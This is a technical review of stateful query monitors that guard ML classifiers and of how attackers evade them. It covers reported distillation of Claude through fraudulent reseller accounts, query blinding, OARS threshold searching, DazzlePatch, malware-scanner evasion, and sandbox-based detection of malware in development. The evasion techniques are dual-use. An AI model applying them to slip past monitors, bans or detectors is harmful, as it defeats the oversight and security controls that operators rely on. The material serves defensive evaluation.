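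Each account made about 670 exchanges on average. At 50 cents per phone verification, 24,000 accounts would cost $12,000, or about 75 cents per 1,000 exchanges. The real accounts may well have cost more, since Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China and the companies went through resellers. At 670 queries per account, copying a malware detector with 100,000 queries would take about 150 accounts.

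The resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, so bans did not stop them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which makes it risky to treat every account in a network alike. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made the accounts harder to link to each other.

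Anthropic says that a single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless. The pattern became visible when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A monitor that checks each account separately could easily miss that pattern.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still involved over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

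Later figures are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including more distillation, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, or roughly 850 per account.

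All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they include only activity that it detected. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, telling a US congressional committee that Chinese firms had extracted extensive data from ChatGPT.

In response to the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts.

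## Transforming queries to avoid the similarity check

A shared query store and linked accounts only help if the monitor can recognise that two queries are related. An attacker can therefore keep the same accounts and change the queries so that each one looks new. Nearly all the evidence comes from images, as in the section on similarity monitors.

### Disguising the query and recovering the answer

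Chen and colleagues described this countermeasure, called query blinding, when they proposed their 2019 scheme. Feng and colleagues define it by two functions. The blinding function randomly disguises a sample *x* as *x*′, differently each time, so that *x*′ is not too similar to earlier queries. The revealing function uses the detector's answer for *x*′ to estimate its answer for *x*. For example, an attacker might rotate an image slightly, submit it, and assume that the answer also holds for the unrotated image.

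Blinding works only if the transformation hides a query's similarity to earlier ones from the monitor while barely changing the classifier's output. Rotating an image changes most of its pixel values, which helps it avoid the similarity check. But an attack learns by comparing the classifier's answers to nearly identical images, and the rotation disturbs those answers too.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a small change lowers a score by 0.01, and each random rotation moves the score by about 0.05 in either direction. Averaging *n* answers reduces this noise to about 0.05/√*n*. To get it down to 0.005, half the size of the effect, the attacker needs (0.05/0.005)² = 100 answers for each version of the image. Smaller rotations would require fewer answers but make the queries easier to detect.

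Feng and colleagues tested blinding with six attacks on Blacklight and PIHA, the two monitors that keep one store for all users. They rotated each query by up to 10 degrees and shifted and zoomed it by up to 10%. Five of the attacks succeeded on no more than 2% of images. The sixth, the Square Attack, succeeded on up to 35%, but only where it needed about two queries. Blinding could also make an attack less successful. The NES attack fooled the classifier behind PIHA on 39% of celebrity portraits without blinding and on none with it.

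The attackers in these tests stopped at the first collision, so the results understate how well blinding works. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports an average success rate of just under 8% for blinded attacks on each monitor, but 96% for the Boundary Attack on Blacklight with celebrity portraits. Its attackers may have continued after a refusal. When Feng and colleagues let attackers do so, the success rate for the same combination rose from 0% to 54%.

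### What a refusal gives away

An attacker using query blinding chooses how strongly to disguise each query without knowing how much disguise the monitor requires. Feng and colleagues noticed that the monitor's responses reveal this, because it refuses queries that are too close to earlier ones and answers those that are far enough away. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses these responses to find the smallest change that the monitor accepts.

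Suppose a monitor refuses any query that differs from an earlier one by less than 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who doesn't know this threshold can search for it the way the thief searches for a secret payment limit.

| Try | Size of change | Monitor's reaction | Range that contains the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Answers | 0 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | Refuses | 0.250 to 0.500 |
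| 3 | 0.375 | Answers | 0.250 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.313 | Answers | 0.250 to 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.281 | Refuses | 0.281 to 0.313 |

In a real attack the changes are partly random, and the monitor may refuse one query but accept another with a change of the same size. The attacker therefore has to send several queries at each size and measure the share that the monitor refuses. Feng and colleagues call this stage "adapt".

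The attacker wants the smallest change that passes the similarity check, because smaller changes reveal more about the classifier near the current sample. The attack then continues as usual with changes of about that size. If the monitor still rejects a query, the attacker discards it and draws another at random, a step Feng and colleagues call "resample".

Attacks on images typically use up to three kinds of steps, and OARS adjusts the size of the change in each. The attacker samples points around the current image to estimate which way to move, moves the image in that direction, and then searches for the classifier's boundary between the new image and the original. An attacker can use OARS without knowing which monitor a service runs, or whether it runs one.

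### How well OARS worked on images

Feng and colleagues combined OARS with the same six attacks and kept the monitors on throughout. The table gives the results for 100 images per test. The query counts are averages over successful attacks and include the queries the attacker uses to find the threshold.

| Monitor | Images | Best attack without OARS | Best attack with OARS | Queries for that attack | Weakest attack with OARS |
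|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Small colour images | 0% | 99% (NES) | 1,540 | 81% |
| Blacklight | Large photographs | 0% | 100% (NES) | 10,551 | 38% |
| Blacklight | Celebrity portraits | 0% | 100% (NES) | 7,719 | 73% |
| PIHA | Small colour images | 29% | 99% (Square) | 191 | 67% |
| PIHA | Large photographs | 28% | 100% (SurFree) | 1,892 | 46% |
| PIHA | Celebrity portraits | 39% | 100% (SurFree) | 175 | 70% |

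Returning labels instead of scores would not have helped the defense much. SurFree, an attack that uses only labels, succeeded on 93% of the large photographs and 98% of the portraits with Blacklight in place.

Part of the improvement came from persistence, since the attackers without OARS stopped at the first collision. Replacing refused queries, without first looking for the threshold, was enough for SurFree to succeed on every large photograph and portrait against PIHA. But NES's success rate against Blacklight stayed at 0% until the attacker also adjusted the size of the changes. NES compares many points around one image, and without the adjustment these points are too close together to pass the similarity check.

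Another group has since obtained similar results. In *AdvQDet*'s tests, attacks with OARS succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and 39% to 100% against PIHA, depending on the attack and the images.

The additional queries cost little. NES needs about 900 queries to fool an undefended classifier of small images and 1,540 to fool one that Blacklight protects. At the $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries that commercial services charged, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase that Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for a label-only attack that had to make the classifier give large photographs a particular wrong label. They also used about 1,000 queries to tune each attack for a new set of images, but an attacker has to do this only once.

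A query cap would hinder these attacks more than the price does. At 1,000 queries a day, the NES attack on large photographs would take 11 days from one account. But Blacklight does not limit how many dissimilar queries a user can make, so the attacker could finish in a day with 11 accounts.

The principle also seems to apply to text. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, always succeeded against an undefended classifier of film reviews, but Blacklight reduced its success rate to zero. In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues raised the rate to 78% by adjusting how many characters each query changed. They had to alter 20% of the words on average, which a human reader would probably notice.

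### Repairs that did not work

A defender can respond by making the monitor stricter. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that it refused queries with more than 15 matching hashes out of 50 instead of more than 25. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacker's search for the threshold ended at a higher value, and the attacker spaced the queries further apart.

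Other changes to the monitor did not help much either:

| Change to the monitor | Success with OARS on small colour images |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Over 63% for all six attacks |
| Other window lengths and brightness levels, with false positives held at 0.2% | 80% to 100% |
| PHash, a common perceptual hash, in place of Blacklight's fingerprint | 99% for NES |
| PDQ, Facebook's perceptual hash, in place of the fingerprint | 96% for NES |
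| Blacklight and PIHA together | 63% to 95% |

Running two monitors together fails for the same reason as raising the threshold. The attacker does not need to know which monitor refused a query and can treat the pair as one stricter monitor. Honest users face false positives from both.

Lee and colleagues found a way to evade Blacklight without using many queries to find its threshold. Blacklight compares hashes as a quick substitute for measuring how similar two images are, so an attacker can look for similar images whose hashes differ. Moving one pixel value to another quantization level changes the hash of every window that contains it, so a few well-spaced changes can alter nearly all the hashes while leaving the image almost the same.

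### Judging a group of queries together

OARS keeps each query just far enough from its closest match in the store, but it still produces hundreds of queries that are somewhat alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes a monitor that looks at the whole group. It works as follows:

1. The monitor links each new query to the most similar stored one, unless the similarity is very low. Linked queries form a group.
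2. It adds up the similarities of all the links in a group to get the group's anomaly score.
3. A statistical test picks out groups whose scores are far above the rest.
4. A neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group. An attack tends to produce clusters of samples around one point, then around the next, while harmless queries link up at random.
5. The monitor refuses new queries that belong to a group it has classified as an attack.

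The score is a sum because an average would not reflect the number of queries. Suppose an attacker submits 200 queries, and each one after the first has a similarity of only 0.2 to its closest predecessor. Two honest users happen to submit pictures with a similarity of 0.3. The attacker's average is lower, but the attacker's sum is 199 × 0.2 = 39.8, while the honest users' sum is 0.3.

The monitor's designers tested it with the same six attacks on four sets of images. With OARS, the attacks succeeded against it 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The Blacklight and PIHA figures are probably not a separate confirmation of Feng and colleagues' results, because they match to the percentage point where the two papers cover the same images. In one recorded attack, every individual similarity stayed below the threshold, but the group's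 score kept rising, and the attacker ran out of usable directions after 614 queries.

The new monitor also wrongly flagged fewer harmless images that resemble each other. On frames from 100 YouTube videos of faces, its false positive rate was 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

The weakness is that the neural network examines a group only once it contains at least 15 queries. On average, the monitor detected attacks without OARS after about 20 queries, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA. Its worst results against attacks with OARS were 20% for the Square Attack and 18% for QEBA, both on small images, which the designers attribute to these attacks sometimes succeeding within ten queries. The Android malware attacks described earlier also usually need about ten queries.

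The monitor also clears its memory every 24 hours. Its designers calculate that an attacker who stopped at each detection and waited for the next reset would need 333 days on average. They divide 6,721 queries, the average for an attack without any defense, by the 20.2 queries that an attacker can make before detection. The time varies widely, however. SurFree needs 167 queries for a small image and can make about 45 before detection, so the same calculation gives four days.

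### Training the monitor to recognise altered copies

*AdvQDet* instead tries to make the comparison between images so accurate that attackers have no weakness to exploit. It uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and trains additional inputs for it while leaving the model itself unchanged. The training rewards similar descriptions for two altered copies of one photograph and different descriptions for different photographs. Some altered copies have ordinary crops and colour changes, while others have changes calculated to mislead the model.

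The designers tested seven attacks on five sets of images. None succeeded, and the monitor detected them after 2.66 queries on average. Six of the attacks still failed when combined with OARS, and the monitor detected them after 2.94 queries on average. Even an attacker who knew every detail of the monitor, but not of the classifier behind it, was detected within five queries.

OARS needs to change each query enough to get it past the monitor, but not so much that the answer is no longer useful. These results suggest that no amount of random noise meets both conditions against AdvQDet, and an attacker learns very little if queries are refused at every noise level.

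AdvQDet's designers did not report how often the monitor flags harmless images. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues measured how often it matched a picture of one German traffic sign to a picture of a different sign. At the threshold the designers had used for these images, it did so for 0.5% of the stop signs, 32% of the 30 km/h signs and 73% of the 80 km/h signs. Speed limit signs differ only in their digits, so a monitor trained to ignore small changes easily confuses them.

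Malware scanners could have a similar problem. Two programs made with the same installer software may be nearly identical except for the part that determines whether they are malicious.

### Using the order of the answers

The detector that Lee and colleagues presented in June 2026 combines a strict similarity check with the test described earlier for a trend in the classifier's scores. The trend test allows the similarity check to flag more queries without blocking honest users. The operator can run the trend test even if the service returns only labels, because the operator still has access to the scores.

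The first check resembles Blacklight's, with two changes aimed at OARS. It groups pixel values into coarser levels, so an attacker has to make larger changes to move a value to another level. It also rounds values up or down partly at random, so two nearly identical images may pass by chance, which misleads an attacker looking for the threshold. In the tests, OARS settled on smaller changes when the rounding was random than when it was fixed, and these were too small to avoid detection reliably.

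OARS settled on changes about twice as large as those for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues tried two attacks with OARS, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries, even with the second test switched off.

The experiment used only 20 images from each of two collections. If an attack fails on all 20 images, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The results for Blacklight also conflict. Lee and colleagues found that the same two attacks with OARS never succeeded against it on small images, whereas Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 82% and 98%, and the AdvQDet tests gave 100% for both. The attacks may therefore have been weaker in this experiment, which would make the new detector look stronger than it is.

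The next table shows how the three newer monitors did in their designers' own tests with OARS. The detection figures for query provenance analysis and the two-phase detector come from attacks without OARS.

| Monitor | What it compares | Attacks with OARS | Average success | Queries until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query provenance analysis | Groups of linked queries | Six, on four image sets | 4% | About 20 |
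| AdvQDet | Closest stored query, with a specially trained model | Six, on two image sets | 0% | About 3 |
| Two-phase detector | Similar queries, then the trend in their scores | Two, on two image sets, first phase only | 0% | 20 on small images, 45 on large ones |

### A new frame for every query

Ali and colleagues examined three monitors whose designers had reported near-total protection against OARS: query provenance analysis, AdvQDet and GWAD. GWAD analyses how the changes from one query to the next relate to each other and looks for the pattern of a known attack.

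The ordinary Square Attack was enough to evade GWAD. When it could change each pixel value by up to 5% of the range, it succeeded on more than 99% of small images, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. GWAD's original tests had covered only attacks with a limit on the overall change to an image.

The same difference affected results against query provenance analysis. With a limit on the overall change, the Square Attack succeeded 1% of the time. When Ali and colleagues limited the change to each pixel instead, success rose to 32.5%, even though the monitor flagged 98% of the queries. A version that altered many small squares at once succeeded 59.5% of the time.

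AdvQDet performed much better. Ali and colleagues confirmed that it stopped the Square Attack with OARS: only the first three of the attack's 700 queries got past the monitor. They then developed DazzlePatch, a form of query blinding. The attacker cuts out the centre of the target image and places it in a different photograph for each query. The monitor therefore receives pictures with different surroundings, while the classifier's answer still depends largely on the centre. After the last query, the attacker puts the original border back.

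Restoring the original border can undo the attack, because the altered centre was never tested with that border. DazzlePatch therefore continues after the first wrong answer until the classifier gives that answer a higher confidence. Without this extra margin, the success rate of a single run fell from 21% to 13.5%. The borders also had to be real photographs. When Ali and colleagues used random noise instead, AdvQDet flagged more than 99% of the queries and the attack succeeded 5% of the time.

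They also allowed restarts, in which an attacker whose run fails waits until the service empties its query store, then begins again from a different random starting point. The table gives the share of 200 large photographs on which each attack had succeeded by that stage. In the last column, the attacks could also make larger changes, up to 9% of each pixel value's range, which are more visible but leave the objects easy to recognise.

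| Monitor | Attack | Queries flagged in first run | After one run | After five runs | After all runs, with larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query provenance analysis | Square, many squares | 17% | 59.5% | 67.5% | 96.0% (15 runs) |
| Query provenance analysis | DazzlePatch | 3% | 34.5% | 54.5% | 87.5% (15 runs) |
| AdvQDet | Square, many squares | Almost 100% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 49.0% (22 runs) |
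| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 41% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 75.5% (22 runs) |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 56% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 49.0% (22 runs) |

AdvQDet's claim of 0% therefore no longer holds, but the 75.5% is a cumulative figure for an attacker who can make more visible changes than the designers allowed. At the original limit of 5%, DazzlePatch reached 39% after ten runs. If the service emptied its store once a day, 22 runs would take about three weeks.

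Some of these successes are also poor evidence of how well the monitor works. The Square Attack with many squares succeeded on 14% of images even though AdvQDet flagged almost every query, so it must have fooled the classifier within its first few attempts. No similarity monitor can stop an attack that succeeds on the first query, and each restart gives the attacker another chance. A more robust classifier would reduce these successes.

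The last row of the table shows the results when the system also cuts a random section out of each image and enlarges it to full size. This removes part of the borrowed border, so the centres make up more of the images that AdvQDet compares. With cropping, DazzlePatch's success rate after 22 runs was 49.0% instead of 75.5%. This was no higher than the Square Attack's rate without cropping, even though the Square Attack does nothing to hide the similarity of its queries.

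Cropping does not remove the weakness entirely. When Ali and colleagues gave DazzlePatch more queries, more borrowed photographs and a smaller centre, its success rate in a single run against the improved system rose from 11% to 17%. Random cropping can also remove part of an image that the system needs to answer an honest user correctly. Malware scanners have no obvious equivalent to cropping, because ignoring a random part of a file risks missing malicious code.

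DazzlePatch needs the classifier's scores. Ali and colleagues expect that it could also work with labels but have not tested this. They also did not test the two-phase detector by Lee and colleagues.

### What to send back after a detection

OARS works because a refusal is a clear and immediate signal. A service can respond to a collision in other ways, some of which reveal less. The list in *AdvQDet* and the discussion by Feng and colleagues cover most of the options:

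| Response | What the attacker can learn | What happens to an honest user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | This query was too similar to an earlier one | Gets no answer |
| Ban the account | The same, at the cost of an account | Loses the account |
| Slow the account down | The monitor suspects this account | Has to wait |
| Return a random label | Little from one answer, more from many | May get a wrong answer |
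| Add noise to the score | Roughly which way to move, after averaging | Gets a less accurate score |
| Repeat the answer to the similar stored query | Little, unless identical scores give it away | Gets a wrong answer if the two samples differ in what matters |

An attacker learns as much from a ban as from a refusal, but has to buy a new account after a ban. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports an OARS attack on a large photograph in which 97.4% of 3,075 queries got past Blacklight, leaving about 80 refusals. If each refusal had been a ban, and each new account had cost 26 cents, the attack would have cost about $21 more.

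Bans would hurt attackers much more if the monitor were AdvQDet. The 22 runs of DazzlePatch could take up to 15,400 queries per image, and AdvQDet would flag about half of them. Replacing the 8,000 banned accounts would cost around $2,100 per image. A more accurate monitor makes bans more effective, but the high false positive rate on traffic signs would also make them very unfair to honest users.

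Random labels make it harder to find the threshold, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to recognise them from the pattern of answers over many queries. Random labels can also cause the kind of error an attacker wants, because a user who submits the same unaltered image twice may get a wrong label the second time.

Answering suspicious queries at random would defeat the purpose of the detector in many security services. An email gateway or online shop uses the answer to decide whether to deliver a message or accept a payment, so a random "benign" lets the attack through. The only safe false answer is "malicious", and an attacker who gets it for every variant can't tell which change helped. But a developer whose installer was wrongly flagged would also keep getting it, even after fixing whatever caused the first alarm.

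AdvQDet repeats the answer it gave to the most similar stored query instead of refusing to answer, so that the attacker gets no new information and an honest user still gets the right answer in most cases. If the service returns only labels, the attacker may not notice the repetition, since neighbouring samples often have the same label anyway. Repetition would be easier to notice if the service returned precise scores, because two different samples rarely get exactly the same score.

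The method assumes that similar samples should get the same answer, which is reasonable for two photographs of one dog. But with the traffic signs, a driver-assistance system could submit an 80 km/h sign and get back the stored answer for a different speed limit. An attacker could also exploit the assumption by submitting a harmless program and then a near-copy with malicious code added. A scanner that repeated its stored answer would label the second file benign without examining it.

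## Watching submissions to malware scanners

With programs, a monitor can't count on an attacker's queries resembling one another, or on honest users' queries being different.

Inserting code that never runs can switch dozens of features from 0 to 1 at once, so two consecutive queries may differ as much as two unrelated programs. However, Rashid and Such point out that some core features must stay switched on in every variant because the malicious code depends on them, so a monitor can look for those features as well.

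Honest users often submit near-copies. For example, a software company releases an app update that changes a few functions, someone repackages a popular app with a translated menu, or a developer resubmits an installer after a false alarm. Honest users also submit near-copies of malware, because criminals often send each victim a slightly different file, and two analysts may each upload a version they caught.

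### How MalProtect scores a query

MalProtect, a monitor Rashid and Such presented in 2023, checks each query before it reaches the classifier. It keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users in one store. Each new query replaces the oldest, so the store never has to be emptied and refilled.

The distance between two programs is the number of features in which they differ. MalProtect calculates six scores for every query:

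| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*d*avg − *d*) / *d*avg | A small distance *d* to the closest stored query |
| 2 | (*s* − *s*avg) / *s*avg | Many switched-on features *s* in common with a stored query |
| 3A | (*n* − *n*avg) / *n*avg | More switched-on features *n* than in most training programs |
| 3B | (*n* − *C*) / *C* | More switched-on features than in recent queries |
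| 4A | (*r* − *r*max) / *r*max | A higher reconstruction loss *r* than for any training program |
| 4B | (*r* − *C*) / *C* | A higher reconstruction loss than for recent queries |

The averages and the maximum come from the training data. In scores 3B and 4B, *C* is the mean of the stored queries plus three standard deviations, a level that few ordinary queries should exceed.

The reconstruction loss comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Because it learned from ordinary programs, it rebuilds those fairly accurately. It should make more errors on a program with an unusual combination of features, such as a banking trojan padded with code from a calculator.

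The next table applies three of the formulas to invented programs. On average, a training program has 60 features switched on, and a pair of training programs shares 25 of these and differs in 70 features. The original malware has 45 features switched on and is already in the store.

| New query | Features on | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malware with 5 features added | 50 | 0.93 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
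| The malware with 60 features added | 105 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| An unrelated benign program | 60 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A new version of a stored benign program | 60 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0 |

(Rashid and Such describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, but the formulas can give values outside that range.)

Adding 60 features at once takes the variant far from the original and lowers score 1. Score 2 doesn't change, because the variant still has all 45 original features, and score 3A rises. Combining the scores therefore catches an attacker who would evade a simple distance check. But the new version of the benign program gets higher similarity scores than either malware variant. Only the number of features and the reconstruction loss could show that its developer is harmless.

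Another model turns the six scores into a decision. Rashid and Such tried logistic regression, which adds up the scores with learned weights, and a small neural network. They trained both on more than 1,000 synthetic examples, which they made by filling the store with random programs, submitting ordinary and attack queries, and recording the scores each time. The two models did about equally well.

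Score 4A influenced the decisions most, in both models and on all the data. The similarity scores mattered less. However, scores 3A and 4A compare the new query only with the training data and do not use the query store. Much of MalProtect's protection may therefore come from recognising odd programs one at a time, which a detector that does not store queries could also do.

When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns the verdict "malware" instead of refusing the query. The attacker can't tell whether the classifier or the monitor produced that verdict, which should make an attack like OARS harder. For an honest developer, a false verdict could be worse than no answer if customers' computers then delete the program.

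### MalProtect against earlier monitors

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on three collections with equal numbers of malicious and benign programs. AndroZoo had 31,556 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, SLEIPNIR had 39,392 Windows programs, and DREBIN had 11,120 older Android apps. The number of features ranged from 10,000 for AndroZoo to 58,975 for DREBIN. The attacks started from about 230 malware samples in each collection.

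The stronger of the two main attacks is a gray-box attack, in which the attacker has the classifier's training data but doesn't know its internal settings or that a monitor is present. The attacker copies features from benign programs into the malware, starting with the most common ones. The table shows the average success rate against six classifiers, all designed to resist attacks. The figures without a monitor are peak rates, so they may exaggerate the difference somewhat.

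| Data | No monitor | Fixed distance rule | PRADA | 2019 scheme | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The fixed distance rule flags a query that differs from a stored one in fewer than ten features. PRADA, a monitor other researchers designed to detect model copying, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. PRADA also flagged a large share of benign programs on nearly all the data, which makes its 19.3% on the Windows programs less impressive.

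MalProtect detected the gray-box attack after about six queries on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and two on DREBIN. The attack never succeeded more than about 20% of the time against any classifier MalProtect protected. A weaker attacker, who had no training data and chose features at random, succeeded at most 18% of the time.

The comparison puts the 2019 scheme at a disadvantage. Rashid and Such had no encoder for programs equivalent to the scheme's image encoder, so they compared the raw features. They also kept its average over the 50 closest queries, although most of the attacks in these tests succeeded within 100 queries. A version with fewer neighbours and an encoder trained on programs might have done better.

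A monitor that takes six queries to detect an attack is fast but may still be too slow. The REPLICANT attack on Android detectors needed only 3.6 queries on average when its surrogate model closely matched the target. Nobody seems to have tested REPLICANT against MalProtect, which scores how unusual a program is and so might detect some of the attack's variants at the first attempt.

Rashid and Such report that MalProtect's false positive rate stays close to that of the classifier alone. But in their test, attack samples made up 10% to 90% of the queries, and the benign programs were a random selection. A real scanner receives a much smaller share of attack queries and many more successive versions of the same program, so the test gives little evidence of how often MalProtect would flag an honest developer.

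### A single adaptive attack

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knows exactly how MalProtect works. This attacker adds fewer features per query so that no variant has suspiciously many, and removes some existing features each time so that the variants have less in common. The test covered one of the six classifiers and only the Android collections, because an attacker can add features in the Windows data but not remove them.

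The attack did not succeed significantly more often than the gray-box one. In some cases, its success rate fell as the attacker removed more features. Rashid and Such think the attacker was also removing features that had helped the sample look benign. If so, the attack failed partly because of its own design, and its failure is only weak evidence that MalProtect works.

The attack follows two rules of thumb instead of searching for changes that keep all six scores low. An attacker with full knowledge could run a private copy of the monitor and discard any variant it flags before submitting anything. Blacklight also withstood every attack its designers tried, but Feng and colleagues later designed one that defeated it.

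No independent group seems to have tested MalProtect since. Ali and colleagues found weaknesses in several newer monitors that were claimed to give near-perfect protection, but those monitors were for images.

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect only in feature space. They reversed changes that would obviously break a program, and they cite earlier work in which just over 60% of samples made this way ran as expected in a sandbox. Some of the attacks that succeeded in their tests, with or without MalProtect, would therefore probably not have produced working malware.

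### IIoT-SDA and the problem of broken programs

IIoT-SDA, the malware monitor for industrial devices, is closer to the image monitors. Feng and colleagues describe how it arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like the pixels of a greyscale image. A trained encoder reduces the grid to a shorter description, which the monitor compares with the 11 closest queries from the same account.

Feng and colleagues ran their six image attacks on 100 samples, with and without OARS:

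| Attack | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |
| Square | 57% | 100% | 615 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |
| QEBA | 0% | 100% | 675 |
| SurFree | 91% | 98% | 455 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 30% | 398 |

OARS defeated the monitor with five of the six attacks. SurFree already succeeded 91% of the time without any attempt to avoid detection, so OARS had little room to improve it.

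But these attacks change numbers in a grid that represents a program. In a program for a PC processor, adding 1 to a certain byte turns the instruction "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", which can send the program down the wrong path. The attacks on IIoT-SDA could make changes of up to 20% of the range, four times the limit for images. Feng and colleagues do not report checking whether the altered programs still ran, and most of them almost certainly would not have.

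The query-blinding test was even further from real malware. Feng and colleagues rotated, shifted and zoomed the grids as they had done with photographs, but a program would not run after its bytes were rotated by ten degrees. Even with these unrealistic changes, blinding succeeded on at most 14% of samples.

The results show that IIoT-SDA's similarity check reveals its own threshold, as the image monitors do, but not that a malware author could get a working program past it. An attacker can freely change some bytes in a program, such as unused space between sections, but an attack limited to those bytes might fail or need many more queries. A proper test would run attacks on real programs, such as DroidBreaker's, against a monitor that watches the queries. Neither MalProtect nor IIoT-SDA has been tested this way.

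### Malware under development in a sandbox's records

Two studies avoid the problem of artificial attacks by examining real submissions. They search a service's records for malware still in development and report it to analysts, without trying to block queries.

Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, searched the records of Anubis, a public sandbox that ran submitted programs and reported what they did. They wanted files that individual users had submitted before anyone else had come across them, and they filtered out the rest:

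| Files remaining after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All submissions, 2006 to 2013 | 32,294,094 |
| From ordinary users, not bulk submitters | 6,660,022 |
| Not also in a bulk submission | 522,699 |
| New to the antivirus company Symantec | 420,750 |
| New to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Proper Windows programs | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

The last step removed packed programs, whose code is hard to inspect because it is compressed or encrypted. These made up a third of the programs left at that point and probably included a good deal of malware, since criminals often pack their programs.

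Graziano and colleagues then looked for files that were more than 70% similar and arrived within seven days of each other. If file B resembled file A, and a later file C resembled B, all three went into one group, so a group could include files from months of work on the same project. They found 5,972 groups, with 4.5 files each on average. When they tried windows of two to 15 days, shorter ones missed many groups and longer ones brought no benefit.

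An expert examined by hand 157 of these groups of new, similar files, which individual users had submitted within days of each other, and judged that 66 showed malware under development and 91 did not. A monitor that treated every such group as the work of an attacker would therefore have been wrong about most of them. The other 91 were not necessarily harmless, because some could have been variants of existing malware that users had come across.

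Graziano and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the groups apart using dozens of other clues. These included how soon the user submitted a program after compiling it, how similar the file names were, and whether the program contacted the network it was submitted from. An author testing whether malware can send back stolen data may well use their own computer as the destination. In cross-validation, the classifier caught 97.4% of the development cases with a false positive rate of 3.7%. In another test, on 30% of the groups, it caught every development case but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the others.

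It flagged 3,038 groups, and antivirus engines later recognised malware in 1,474 of them. Many of the rest contained probes, small programs that collect information about the sandbox and send it back. Symantec later found 228 of the files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after their authors had submitted them to Anubis. Some had reached more than 1,000 computers.

One group of submissions is an example of a real probing run. Someone submitted three versions of a trojan, at 16:59, 17:06 and 17:14. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The second had a new check for signs of a sandbox and stopped after five seconds, so the sandbox had little behaviour to report. In the third, only the check had changed. The author compiled each version less than a minute before submitting it.

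### AMDHunter's search of VirusTotal

In *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2016) looked for the same behaviour on VirusTotal. Their system, AMDHunter, processed 153 million submissions over 102 days, from October 2015 to January 2016. About a third were Android files. The submissions, 1.5 million a day, were far too many to download and analyse.

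AMDHunter works in two stages. The first uses only the information that comes with each submission. A submitter counts as more suspicious if their files are new to VirusTotal, have names containing words such as "test" or "debug", or arrive through the anonymity network Tor. This stage also looks for similar files that fewer and fewer engines flag. A submitter who sends many kinds of file counts as less suspicious, since malware authors tend to concentrate on a few.

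In the second stage, AMDHunter downloads the files of suspicious submitters and looks for evidence that the submitters wrote them. If an app was finished less than a day before it was submitted, its author probably submitted it, because apps that victims have come across are usually older. Other evidence includes a shared signing certificate and similar screens, code or behaviour.

| Stage | Submitters remaining |
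|---|---|
| All submitters | 978,447 |
| With Android files | 85,899 |
| Suspicious after the first stage | 3,078 |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 1,623 |

The 1,623 submitters came from 83 countries and had submitted 13,855 files. At first, 64% of these files were not flagged by any antivirus engine. Huang and colleagues examined 890 of these and concluded that all were malicious, though in 752 cases they relied on similarity to known malware. They later rescanned 198 of the 890, and over about three weeks the engines had come to detect only two. One submitter was building apps that imitated bank log-in screens, and AMDHunter tracked the apps as the submitter added more banks.

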